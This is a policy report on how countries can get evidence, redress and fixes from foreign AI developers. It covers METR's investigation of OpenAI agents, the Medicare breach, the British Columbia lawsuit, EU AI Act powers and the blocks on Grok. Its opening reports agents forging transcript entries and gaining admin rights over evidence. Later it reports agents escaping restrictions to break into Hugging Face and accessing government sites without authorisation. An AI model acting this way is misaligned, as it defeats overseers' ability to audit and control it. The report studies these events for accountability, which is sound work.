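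The agents had also tampered with their transcripts, the equivalent of a flight recorder. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, an agent had replaced what it did with a false entry. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but it could not rule out better forgeries. Resets of the agents' environments had also wiped some recent activity. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had held administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

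The investigators also relied heavily on AI for their analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read them and pick out passages for people to check. About 5 percent of the attacking agents had run on the same model. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR saw no sign that it lied but was not confident of catching it if it had. An investigator with more time could compare answers from several companies' models, though people would still have to settle the differences.

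METR's investigation did not cover the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, similar behaviour in training since May, the company's safeguards or its planned repairs. METR also did not check OpenAI's separate report on the incident. A government could not determine from METR's findings whether the models were now safe to use.

The equivalent in aviation would be a manufacturer choosing the investigators, limiting their questions and editing the report. METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this had influenced judgement calls during drafting, but it stood by its conclusions. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the copy of the report on the discussion forum LessWrong, one reader blamed OpenAI for the terms and asked for "NTSB-level access", required by law if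 companies refused it.

The criticism of the terms is fair, but so is METR's view that the exercise set a useful precedent. No law discussed here would have given independent researchers access to the raw transcripts 16 days after the attack ended. But the next developer can decline such an arrangement, and an affected country has no part in it even when a developer offers it.

### Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board

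Australia already has a body for no-blame investigations, which look into causes separately from any inquiry into guilt or liability. The Cyber Security Act 2024 created the Cyber Incident Review Board to review certain cyber incidents and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. That part of the Act took effect in May 2025.

The Board resembles an aviation investigator in several ways. The Act provides for its independence, forbids disclosure of its draft reports, and limits how information from companies can be used as evidence against them. Its chair can request information from anyone involved and require certain organisations to produce documents, with a civil penalty for refusing. The Board leaves sensitive material out of the published report and puts it in a protected version.

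It was designed for cyber incidents, though, and its powers concern documents. It has no express power to run a model or question the agent again. It could probably review the Medicare access, since an incident carried out over the internet can qualify, but not the false ranking of a heart attack in a hospital, because nobody interfered with a computer there. The Act provides no seat for the developer's country, so an American official would take part only by invitation. A penalty notice has little force against a company whose records and staff are in California.

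The Board would have been a better choice than PM&C for examining the government's own delays in the Medicare case, because it is independent of the agencies involved. To examine the agent as well, it would need people who can read transcripts and test models. The Act lets it draw on an expert panel, so Australia could recruit such people to the panel before the next incident, without waiting for the new AI law.

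## Obtaining evidence and redress from a developer in another country

Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board can demand documents, but it cannot make a company in San Francisco hand them over. An affected country has other ways to obtain a foreign developer's records, and some can also lead to compensation or punishment.

| Route | Who can use it | How long it takes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
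| EU demand for information or access to a model | European Commission, through its AI Office | Each request sets its own deadline | Covers only models under the AI Act |
| Mutual legal assistance | Police and prosecutors | About ten months on average, by an American estimate from 2013 | Needs a suspected crime |
| Direct order under the Australia–US agreement | Australian police and some other agencies | Days or weeks | Cannot target an American company |
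| Parliamentary hearing | Legislators | 12 days from announcement to hearing in the Medicare case | No power over people abroad |
| Lawsuit in the developer's country | Anyone with a claim, including a foreign government | Usually years | The court may send the case back to the affected country |
| Request to an American court for evidence to use elsewhere | Parties to a foreign case, and others with an interest in it | Weeks if nobody objects, otherwise many months | The judge may refuse |

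### What regulators can demand

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to question developers about their models and test the models itself. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documents it must keep and any other information needed to check that it complies. A provider that refuses, or sends incorrect or misleading information, risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to report a serious incident. OpenAI did not risk such a fine when it told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials.

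If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can demand access through an API (the interface other software uses to send requests to a model) or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. It can also evaluate one of the most powerful models to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of scientists.

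Testing a model after an incident shows how it behaves today, but an investigator usually wants to know what an agent did on a particular day. The transcripts record that, so the power to demand documents is more useful than the power to test. Neither article allows officials to enter a company's offices. A developer could also argue that the Act doesn't cover an unreleased model like the one in the Medicare case, and leave the EU's courts to decide.

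National authorities in the EU will gain powers over high-risk systems in December 2027 at the earliest. After a death like the one in the Lisbon example, the Portuguese regulator could then demand the Dublin firm's documentation and its training and test data. It could demand the source code only if it needed the code to judge compliance and had exhausted tests and audits based on the other material. Even then, the code might be of limited use, because a neural network's behaviour depends much more on its parameters. For information about the Californian model inside the tool, the regulator would have to ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to send whatever it considers relevant.

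A regulator outside the EU can sometimes get evidence through the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the Commission gather evidence for foreign agencies investigating deceptive or similar commercial practices. This could help a country whose citizens a chatbot has misled, but it is poorly suited to investigating a break-in at a government server. The Commission can decline a request, and its power to help lapses in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

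### What police can request

In mutual legal assistance, one government asks another to collect evidence for a criminal case. Under a treaty between Australia and the United States, Australia sends its requests to the US Department of Justice, whose lawyers take them to an American court. The court can order a company to produce its own records, such as an AI agent's logs. Reading a customer's stored conversations usually requires a search warrant. An American judge can issue one for a foreign government only if the conduct would also be a crime in the United States, punishable by more than a year in prison. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to fulfil a request.

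Under the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty with about 80 member countries, police in one member country can ask another to have computer data preserved at once, for at least 60 days, while they prepare the formal request. Each member keeps a contact point open at all hours. Fast preservation matters in AI incidents because a developer may delete a business customer's transcripts after 30 days. Australia and the United States are members, but China is not, so the convention does not help when the developer is Chinese.

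The convention also allows police to receive data stored in another member country if someone with lawful authority over the data consents. Information Age reports that OpenAI offered "supporting evidence" in its first email. Australian police could therefore have accepted logs from the company without asking the US government, though OpenAI would still have chosen which logs to send.

Australian agencies gained a much faster way to obtain evidence in January 2024, when an agreement between Australia and the United States under the American CLOUD Act took effect. They can now send an order for data directly to an American communications or cloud company, and American privacy law no longer prevents the company from complying. Civil liberties groups opposed the CLOUD Act because it lets foreign police obtain data without an American judge reviewing the request.

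The agreement would have been little use in the Medicare case. An order may not target an American citizen, an American company or anyone located in the United States, and OpenAI was running the agent for itself, so an order would have had to target OpenAI. The agreement also covers only crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the Australian offence of unauthorised access to restricted data has a maximum of two. The agreement would work much better against a fraudster in Melbourne who used an American chatbot to clone voices, because the order would target the fraudster's account.

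### The Sydney hearing

Legislators can act quickly because they don't have to suspect that anyone broke a law. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before the Australian parliament's committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October 2026, less than two weeks after Albanese announced the breach. Sam Altman declined to appear, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

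Kwon apologised and took questions. He said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, had found no further incidents involving Australian websites, and would notify affected organisations immediately in future. According to Information Age, he also said the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to aligning its models had risen to a low double-digit percentage. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting. This may be the most lasting result, since either company will find it harder to oppose the bill planned for 2027.

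The committee had no independent way to check the answers. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told it that the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems and would have notified the government of a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had by then known for eight days that its model had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, and it told the police the day after Orr spoke. That nine-day delay may be consistent with Orr's answer, which was about Australia, but the legislators could not have known to ask about the incident.

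An Australian parliamentary committee can normally summon anyone in the country, and parliament can punish a refusal with a fine of up to 25,000 Australian dollars for a company or up to six months in prison for a person. A summons has no force in California, so Altman was free to decline. The committee therefore couldn't ask him why he had not mentioned the breach when he met Richard Marles in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) notes that OpenAI is courting Australia as a site for huge data centres, which did give it a reason to send someone senior.

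A legislature has far more power over someone within its territory, even a visitor, than over someone abroad. In November 2018, when a British parliamentary committee was investigating Facebook, the founder of an American software company that was suing Facebook visited London on business. Parliament compelled him to hand over internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and the committee published many of them.

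Australian law protects evidence given to parliament, so a prosecutor or plaintiff in Australia couldn't rely on Kwon's testimony to prove a case against OpenAI. This protection does not cover statements on the company's website.

### British Columbia's suit in California

On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people, five of them students, at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia, Canada. On 21 September the province and the local school board sued Sam Altman and four OpenAI entities in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts this as the 38th case over the shooting in that court. The headings of the suit's eight claims are identical to those of the first eight claims in a suit that a victim's family filed in April.

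The province alleges that OpenAI flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the attack. It says OpenAI's reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but the company's leaders declined. The province also alleges that OpenAI deactivated the account for violent misuse and then supplied ChatGPT to the same person again. No court has tested these claims, and OpenAI has not yet responded to the substance of any of the Tumbler Ridge cases.

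The suit relies on California's common law, which is law made by judges through past cases. The main precedent is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which a patient told his psychotherapist that he intended to kill a woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses such a threat must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. No court has applied this duty to an AI company. OpenAI could argue that a therapist knows the patient, while its reviewers see fragments of conversations from hundreds of millions of users. It could also argue that a broad duty would flood the police with reports about people who pose no danger. The province's best reply is its allegation that reviewers had already examined this account and recommended calling the police.

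The kind of loss is another difficulty, because the province wants to recover public spending, including the costs of policing, health care, demolishing the school and building a new one. American courts often refuse to let governments recover the ordinary cost of public services unless a statute allows it. British Columbia passed such statutes before it sued tobacco and opioid companies, but this complaint relies on no such statute. In it, the province repeatedly calls the costs "extraordinary, non-recurring", which Sharma reads as an answer to the expected defence that they are ordinary public costs.

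OpenAI says the proper place for the dispute is British Columbia. An American judge can dismiss a case if a foreign court is available and clearly more convenient, and gives less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the Indian government sued the American company in New York. The court sent the case to India on condition that the company accept the Indian courts' jurisdiction, and the dispute was settled for 470 million dollars in 1989. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the victims, the police and the school are in Canada, but the people who allegedly decided not to call the police worked for a company in California. That makes an American court a more natural choice than it was for Bhopal, where the plant and most of the evidence about the leak were in India.

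### Evidence and judgments across borders

British Columbia says it will amend its complaint once OpenAI produces the chat logs. The American procedure for this, called discovery, gives plaintiffs access to more evidence than most other legal systems do. Each side can demand relevant documents that are not legally privileged, if the request is proportionate, and can question the other side's staff under oath before trial. A judge can penalise a party that withholds or destroys evidence. In the copyright case that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

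Discovery could give an affected country the internal messages that show who knew about a danger and when. But it normally starts only after the parties have met to plan the case, and arguments over which court should hear the case can take up the first year. Both sides must hand over evidence, so OpenAI could ask the province for its records about the shooter. Judges usually let companies mark documents as confidential, which may stop a plaintiff from passing them to a regulator. If the parties settle, the public may never see the evidence.

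An organisation can also sue at home and collect evidence in the United States. Under section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, a federal court may order a person or company in its district to provide documents or testimony for use in a foreign proceeding. The foreign case need not have begun, as long as it is reasonably likely. Services Australia could in principle use this route to ask for the Medicare agent's logs. The judge has wide discretion, and is less inclined to help if the company is the defendant abroad, because the foreign court can order disclosure directly. In 2004 the US Supreme Court ruled that the chip maker AMD could use the law to seek documents from its rival Intel for a European competition case, but the lower court then refused AMD's request.

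*Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, mentions discovery and subpoenas as ways for people affected by a data breach to find out more, and suggests that they might sue for serious invasion of privacy. That claim is weak in the Medicare portal case, because Australian law requires the invasion to be intentional or reckless and OpenAI says it found no evidence that its model accessed personal information. The agency could sue for the cost of its checks and repairs, but that would probably be much less than its legal bill.

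If a home court awards damages, California's courts will generally enforce a foreign judgment for money. They can refuse if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the company, the procedure was unfair or the judgment conflicts with public policy. The policy exception could matter for chatbots, because their developers may claim protection under American free speech law. After the French court ordered Yahoo! to block Nazi material, an American judge ruled in 2001 that free speech law made the order unenforceable in the United States. An appeals court dismissed Yahoo!'s case in 2006 without settling the question.

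The California statute excludes fines and other penalties. If Australia's planned regulator fined OpenAI, it could not collect the fine through a California court and would have to rely on whatever the company owned or earned in Australia. An Australian judgment for compensation could reach OpenAI's assets in California, so a government that wants to recover its costs is better off suing for damages than imposing a fine.

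### Prosecuting a company for what its agent did

Albanese said in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences" over the Medicare breach. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an inquiry would examine criminal charges, but Australia has not brought any.

The government has not publicly explained why. On the day it released the recommendations of its rapid review, ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the access had broken any Australian law. The likeliest explanation is the way Australia defines the offence. To convict someone of unauthorised access to restricted data, a prosecutor has to prove all of the following:

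- the person caused the access;
- an access control system restricted the data;
- the access was unauthorised;
- the person intended to cause it;
- the person knew it was unauthorised.

Location would not have been an obstacle, because the offence covers conduct abroad that has a result in Australia. OpenAI has come close to admitting that the access was unauthorised, writing in its apology that its models accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". At the hearing, Kwon instead said "in ways they were not directed to". His wording denies that anyone at OpenAI intended the access, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that intent.

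The law lets a court attribute acts and intentions to a company, but the acts must be those of an employee, agent or officer. "Agent" here means a person or company authorised to act for another, which excludes AI agents. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie calls AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind" because they cannot hold intent or knowledge. The prosecutor would have to show that the company that deployed the agent had the intent, even if nobody there had directed or foreseen what the agent did.

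A prosecutor might get round this because Australian law can also attribute intention to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. The prosecutor could argue that OpenAI's own staff caused the access by launching the agent, and that the company's culture tolerated agents forcing their way past barriers. Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University, says the models are "programmed to overcome obstacles". But training a model to persist with a hard task is not the same as permitting it to enter a government server, and the prosecutor would need evidence that OpenAI's managers had accepted the risk of such access before 18 June. The obvious evidence to seek would be internal messages about the German wiki and RubyGems incidents in May, which Australian police would have had to request through Washington.

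The government could also have lost OpenAI's cooperation by prosecuting, and PM&C wrote that Australia's efforts would rely on cooperation with developers. That is a reason to be cautious about prosecuting, but a policy of never doing so would most protect the companies that hold the most evidence.

Under the failure-to-prevent offence that the rapid review suggested, a court would ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps to prevent its model's "harmful conduct" (the review's term, as quoted by Information Age). In the Medicare case, the argument would be about the decision to give an experimental model live internet access without the usual safeguards. Toby Walsh told Information Age that prevention could be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet, which is roughly what OpenAI later did. Whether it was reasonable to expect this in June would depend on how much the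 company already knew about its agents' behaviour.

Australia already has an offence of this kind for foreign bribery. Since September 2024, a company has been guilty if an associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company proves it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The bribery offence depends on a person having committed a crime, which an AI model cannot do, so the drafters would have to define "harmful conduct" from scratch. Marles called the Medicare breach "relatively minor", and a court might not consider it harmful enough.

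The burden of proof matters even more in a cross-border case. If the company has to prove that it took reasonable steps, as in the bribery offence, it has a reason to bring its safety records to an Australian court. If the prosecutor has to prove that it did not, the prosecutor needs records from California and has to ask Washington for them. The fast Australia–US channel probably wouldn't help, because the company would be American and an offence that only companies can commit normally carries a fine, not three years in prison.

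Nobody has settled what counts as reasonable when developers cannot predict their models' behaviour, but courts already decide similar questions about dangerous workplaces, where Australian employers can commit a crime without intending any harm. If safety standards were published, courts could measure a company against them. A more serious problem is that the wording covers the company that developed the model, not the one that deployed it. If a Melbourne firm switched off a model's safeguards and its AI agent broke into a hospital's computer systems, the developer could be charged while the firm was not. The developer of an open-weight model could also be charged if a stranger removed its safeguards, unless the courts accepted that it had done all it reasonably could before release.

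The offence could also punish the companies that come forward. Without OpenAI's email, Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach, so a company that stayed silent would have little to fear from the offence. The offence would need to be paired with a duty to report, and the penalty for failing to report would have to be at least as heavy as the penalty for the harm.

Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, says she has also written to Canada's federal ministers to suggest criminal law amendments that would create "a pathway to human accountability for AI's actions". If that means charging individual executives, a conviction could be easier to enforce than one against a company, because countries can extradite people. The United States extradites its own citizens, but only for conduct that is also a crime there, and failing to prevent an AI agent from breaking into a server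 is not yet an American offence.

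## Making a developer abroad fix or withdraw a model

Even if a court makes a developer pay for an incident, the model that caused it can keep running. To stop the harm from recurring, an affected country needs a way to make the foreign company fix the model and a way to check whether it has.

### Kinds of fix

| Fix | How long it takes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on requests or outputs | Hours to days | Users reword the request, or the filter blocks harmless ones |
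| Narrower permissions for an agent | Minutes to hours | The agent finds another route, or can no longer do its job |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day | The earlier version's own faults come back |
| Retraining | Days to months | The behaviour reappears in new situations, or other behaviour changes |
| Regional block | Hours to days | Users disguise their location, and people abroad can still cause harm inside the country |
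| Withdrawal | Hours, for a hosted model | Customers lose a service they rely on, and downloaded copies keep working |

Developers often combine these measures. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with nearly anything they said. Two days later OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an earlier version only works if that version doesn't have the same fault.

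Fixes can also cause new faults. Google tuned its Gemini image generator to show people of varied ethnic backgrounds, because such tools tended to draw mostly white faces. In February 2024 the generator produced racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers and refused some harmless requests. Google stopped it from drawing people and restored the feature about six months later. A regulator that demands a correction within days should expect a filter or a block, because retraining and proper testing take longer.

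Narrowing an agent's permissions removes a capability that a filter would only try to control, but the remaining permissions have to be safe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped through the one service OpenAI still let them use.

### Checking that a fix worked

To check a fix, a regulator should first ask which version of the model is running and what changed. It can then repeat the requests that caused the harm, and reworded versions of them, many times each, because a model can give different answers to the same request. It should test the website, the app and the interface for other companies' software separately, with free and paid accounts, from inside and outside the country. When X, the social network that hosts Grok, limited image replies to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, anyone could still make the same images with X's "Edit image" button or in the separate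 Grok app.

A clean test result does not prove that a model will never comply with a forbidden request. If a model refuses all 3,000 forbidden requests in a test, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 would succeed (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of attempts). By one count in early January, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or 160,000 a day. If people kept trying at that rate and one request in 1,000 succeeded, Grok would still produce 160 such images a day.

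The regulator also has to keep watching after the tests. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the US by sending them a software update, because drivers were relying too heavily on its Autopilot system. The US road safety agency tested updated cars and collected reports of crashes involving them, and four months after the recall it began investigating whether the update was adequate. AI regulators could do the same, but they need complaints from the public as well as their own tests.

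Most regulators lack the staff for this. The EU's evaluation unit for AI models had 36 people just before its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A ministry outside the EU can test a public chatbot with ordinary accounts, but it can't open an account on an experimental model like the one in the Medicare case. For such models, it has to trust the developer or find someone the developer will give access to.

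### Grounding aircraft and suspending medicines

Aviation has a standard way to fix a dangerous design worldwide. The authority in the state of design issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order requiring airlines to inspect, repair or change how they fly an aircraft by a set date. The authority sends the directive to the countries where the aircraft are registered, and they normally adopt it.

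This system failed after the Lion Air crash in October 2018. On 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, but it left the faulty program, MCAS, dependent on a single sensor. In December, the FAA estimated internally that, without a change to the design, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed three months later.

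Other countries did not have to wait for the FAA a second time, because every state controls its own airspace and its own airlines.

| Date in March 2019 | Who acted |
|---|---|
| 10 | Ethiopian Airlines grounds its own 737 MAX aircraft after the crash |
| 11 | China orders its airlines to stop flying the aircraft, and Indonesia follows. The FAA says the aircraft is airworthy |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain, France and Germany ban it. The EU's aviation agency then suspends flights across Europe |
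| 13 | Canada bans it, and the United States follows a few hours later |

The United States, where the Boeing 737 MAX was designed, knew the aircraft best but was among the last to ground it. The foreign bans made the aircraft close to useless until Boeing fixed it, which gave Boeing a strong reason to satisfy regulators outside the United States too. In June 2019, FAA pilots testing the new software in a simulator found another fault, in the way a flight computer handled data, and Boeing had to redesign more of the system. The United States let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, and the EU did so in January 2021 after its own review. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

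Each country's medicines authority can suspend its own approval of a drug, as the different decisions on AstraZeneca's vaccine showed. On 23 September 2010, the European agency recommended suspending rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug linked to heart attacks. The same day, the American agency announced that it would keep the drug on sale with tight restrictions, most of which it lifted in 2013 after re-examining the evidence. A company that wants its drug back in a market has to satisfy that market's authority.

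Aircraft makers and drug companies need approval before they sell a product. An aviation or medicines authority with serious doubts can suspend the approval, and the company then has to show that the product is safe. Most AI models went on sale without approval, so a regulator has nothing to suspend and has to find a law that the developer has broken, often one written for another purpose. China is a partial exception, because companies must register public generative AI services with the internet regulator before launch.

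### What the EU can require

The EU's nearest equivalent to a grounding is Article 93 of the AI Act. The text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* page lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to do three things "where necessary and appropriate":

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the authorised representative;
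- reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk across the EU;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

A provider that ignores a request to fix or withdraw a model risks the same maximum fine as for an unreported incident. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Before any request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the most powerful models offers during that dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

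The first item on the list leaves out Article 55, which contains the duty to report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer for not reporting, but it has to use the second or third item to make the developer change a dangerous model. The second needs an evaluation, which takes time and staff. The third has no condition beyond "necessary and appropriate", so if the Commission used it early, the developer would probably challenge it in court as disproportionate.

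It is also unclear what a recall would involve. The Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it, but does not separately define recall for a model. A developer could disable a hosted model for European customers fairly easily, but for an open-weight model it could only remove its own download page.

On 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The steps it is known to have taken are much milder. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement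 Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September.

Under a draft procedure described by Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This would give a slow investigation more time to finish, but people would still be exposed to the model if it stayed on sale in the meantime.

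National authorities in the EU have separate powers. From December 2027 at the earliest, the market surveillance authority in Portugal could order the Dublin firm to correct, withdraw or recall its patient-ranking tool within 15 working days. If the firm did nothing, the authority could ban the tool in Portugal and notify the other member states. Unless one of them or the Commission objected within three months, all of them would have to restrict it too. Preparations are behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for market surveillance, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

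Data protection authorities can already order a company to stop processing personal data, and back the order with fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide turnover. A chatbot can hardly answer anyone without processing personal data, so such an order can amount to a ban on the service.

### What American law allows

Most of the largest developers are American, but no federal statute gives an agency a general power to recall an AI model. Agencies can act on AI inside products they already regulate, such as cars and medical devices. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. In a 2021 settlement, it made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. That is close to an order to withdraw a model, although the Commission based it on how the company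 obtained the data, not on how the models behaved.

Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid complaint. The law deals with each image after it is published and doesn't require anyone to change the model that made it.

Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A daily penalty would work better than a single fine for getting a model fixed, since each day of delay would cost the company more. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the senators introduce it again.

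California's SB 53 doesn't let the state order a developer to change a model. The attorney general could instead ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, under the state's consumer protection law. According to Dempsey, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in that it may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes. An injunction from a Californian court could change a hosted model for users everywhere, because the engineers and many of the computers are within American courts' reach. A foreign government can ask an attorney general to seek an injunction but can't require it.

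### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting data to train its models, did not tell people about the collection, and had no check on users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. On 11 April the authority published a list of conditions, most of them due by the end of the month, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

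OpenAI had by then published a fuller privacy notice, given people in Europe a form to object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It let people ask for the deletion of false statements about them, but said correcting the statements was technically impossible. The authority had acted under privacy law, and none of the changes it obtained required retraining. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros, and the company said it would appeal.

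The second order had less effect. On 28 January 2025 the authority asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people in Italy could still use the website and download the model's weights for free.

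OpenAI wanted European customers and had appointed a representative in the EU, so it had good reason to end its four-week absence from Italy and avoid similar action by other countries. DeepSeek had little business in Italy to lose. A different Italian regulator, the competition authority, later had more success with DeepSeek. It opened a case in June 2025 over the company's failure to warn users that its answers could be false, and closed it about six months later after DeepSeek accepted binding commitments to give clearer warnings.

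Italy would find it harder to repeat the 2023 order today. OpenAI had no office in the EU then, so any national authority could act against it. Since February 2024 an Irish company has been responsible for its European users' data, which makes Ireland's authority the lead regulator. The Italian authority can still take urgent measures, but only for up to three months. A developer that opens an office in the EU gives one regulator a local company to deal with and limits what the others can do alone.

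### Demands on Grok in early 2026

In January 2026 several governments acted against Grok over its sexualised images of real people. Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block the chatbot, on the weekend of 10 and 11 January (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). The Lowy Institute notes that Malaysia had warned the companies beforehand, and that their safeguards relied largely on users reporting images after they were made. The Philippines announced its own ban on 15 January.

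xAI, the developer, responded in stages. After limiting some image replies to paying users, it said on 14 January that X users would no longer be able to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The Philippines lifted its ban on 21 January and Malaysia on 23 January. Indonesia restored access on 1 February after X Corp promised to comply better with Indonesian law, and called the return conditional and "under strict supervision", as reported in Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). The Indonesian ministry said it would continuously verify how well the new measures worked and would block the service again if it found violations, according to Marketing-Interactive.

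| Authority | Demand | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, over ChatGPT | Stop processing Italians' data, then meet a list of conditions | 30 March 2023 | OpenAI met most conditions; service back after four weeks |
| Italy, over DeepSeek | Stop processing Italians' data | 30 January 2025 | App gone from Italian stores; website and weights still available |
| Japan, over Grok | Improve safeguards; the law has no penalties | 9 January 2026 | No reply after a week |
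| Indonesia, over Grok | Block until the company complied with local law | 10 January 2026 | Access back on 1 February, with conditions |
| Malaysia, over Grok | Block until the company added safeguards | 11 January 2026 | Access back on 23 January |
| Philippines, over Grok | Block until the company removed certain tools | 16 January 2026 | Access back on 21 January |
| Britain, over X and Grok | Investigation of duties to remove illegal content | 12 January 2026 | No decision by 14 October; X changed its age checks |
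| EU, over X and Grok | Investigation of duties to assess and reduce risks | 26 January 2026 | No decision by 3 December |

The three blocks got promises within three weeks, much faster than the formal investigations did, but it is hard to tell how much each block contributed. xAI's announcement of 14 January came after two of the blocks, the start of the British investigation, and a threat from Britain's prime minister to consider banning X, so any of these may have caused it.

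Despite the promises, the service was still hosting sexualised fake images of famous women in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok would still make sexualised images even when the user said the subject had not consented. Any filter in place either does not check for consent or does not run on the route those requests took. By June, the countries that had lifted their blocks had given up their strongest means of pressure, although Indonesia had kept the option of blocking the service again.

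Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, has heavier penalties but a slower procedure. Before deciding, it must gather evidence, issue a provisional finding and let the company respond. It can then fine the company up to 18 million pounds or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases ask a court to make internet providers block the site. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes one change X made before any ruling. When Ofcom told X it had found that some accounts without an age check could still see pornography, the company changed its system immediately. That fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation.

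According to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot if its users interact only with it, it doesn't search several websites and it can't produce pornography. If such a chatbot worsened a user's delusions, Ofcom would have no power under the Act to demand a fix.

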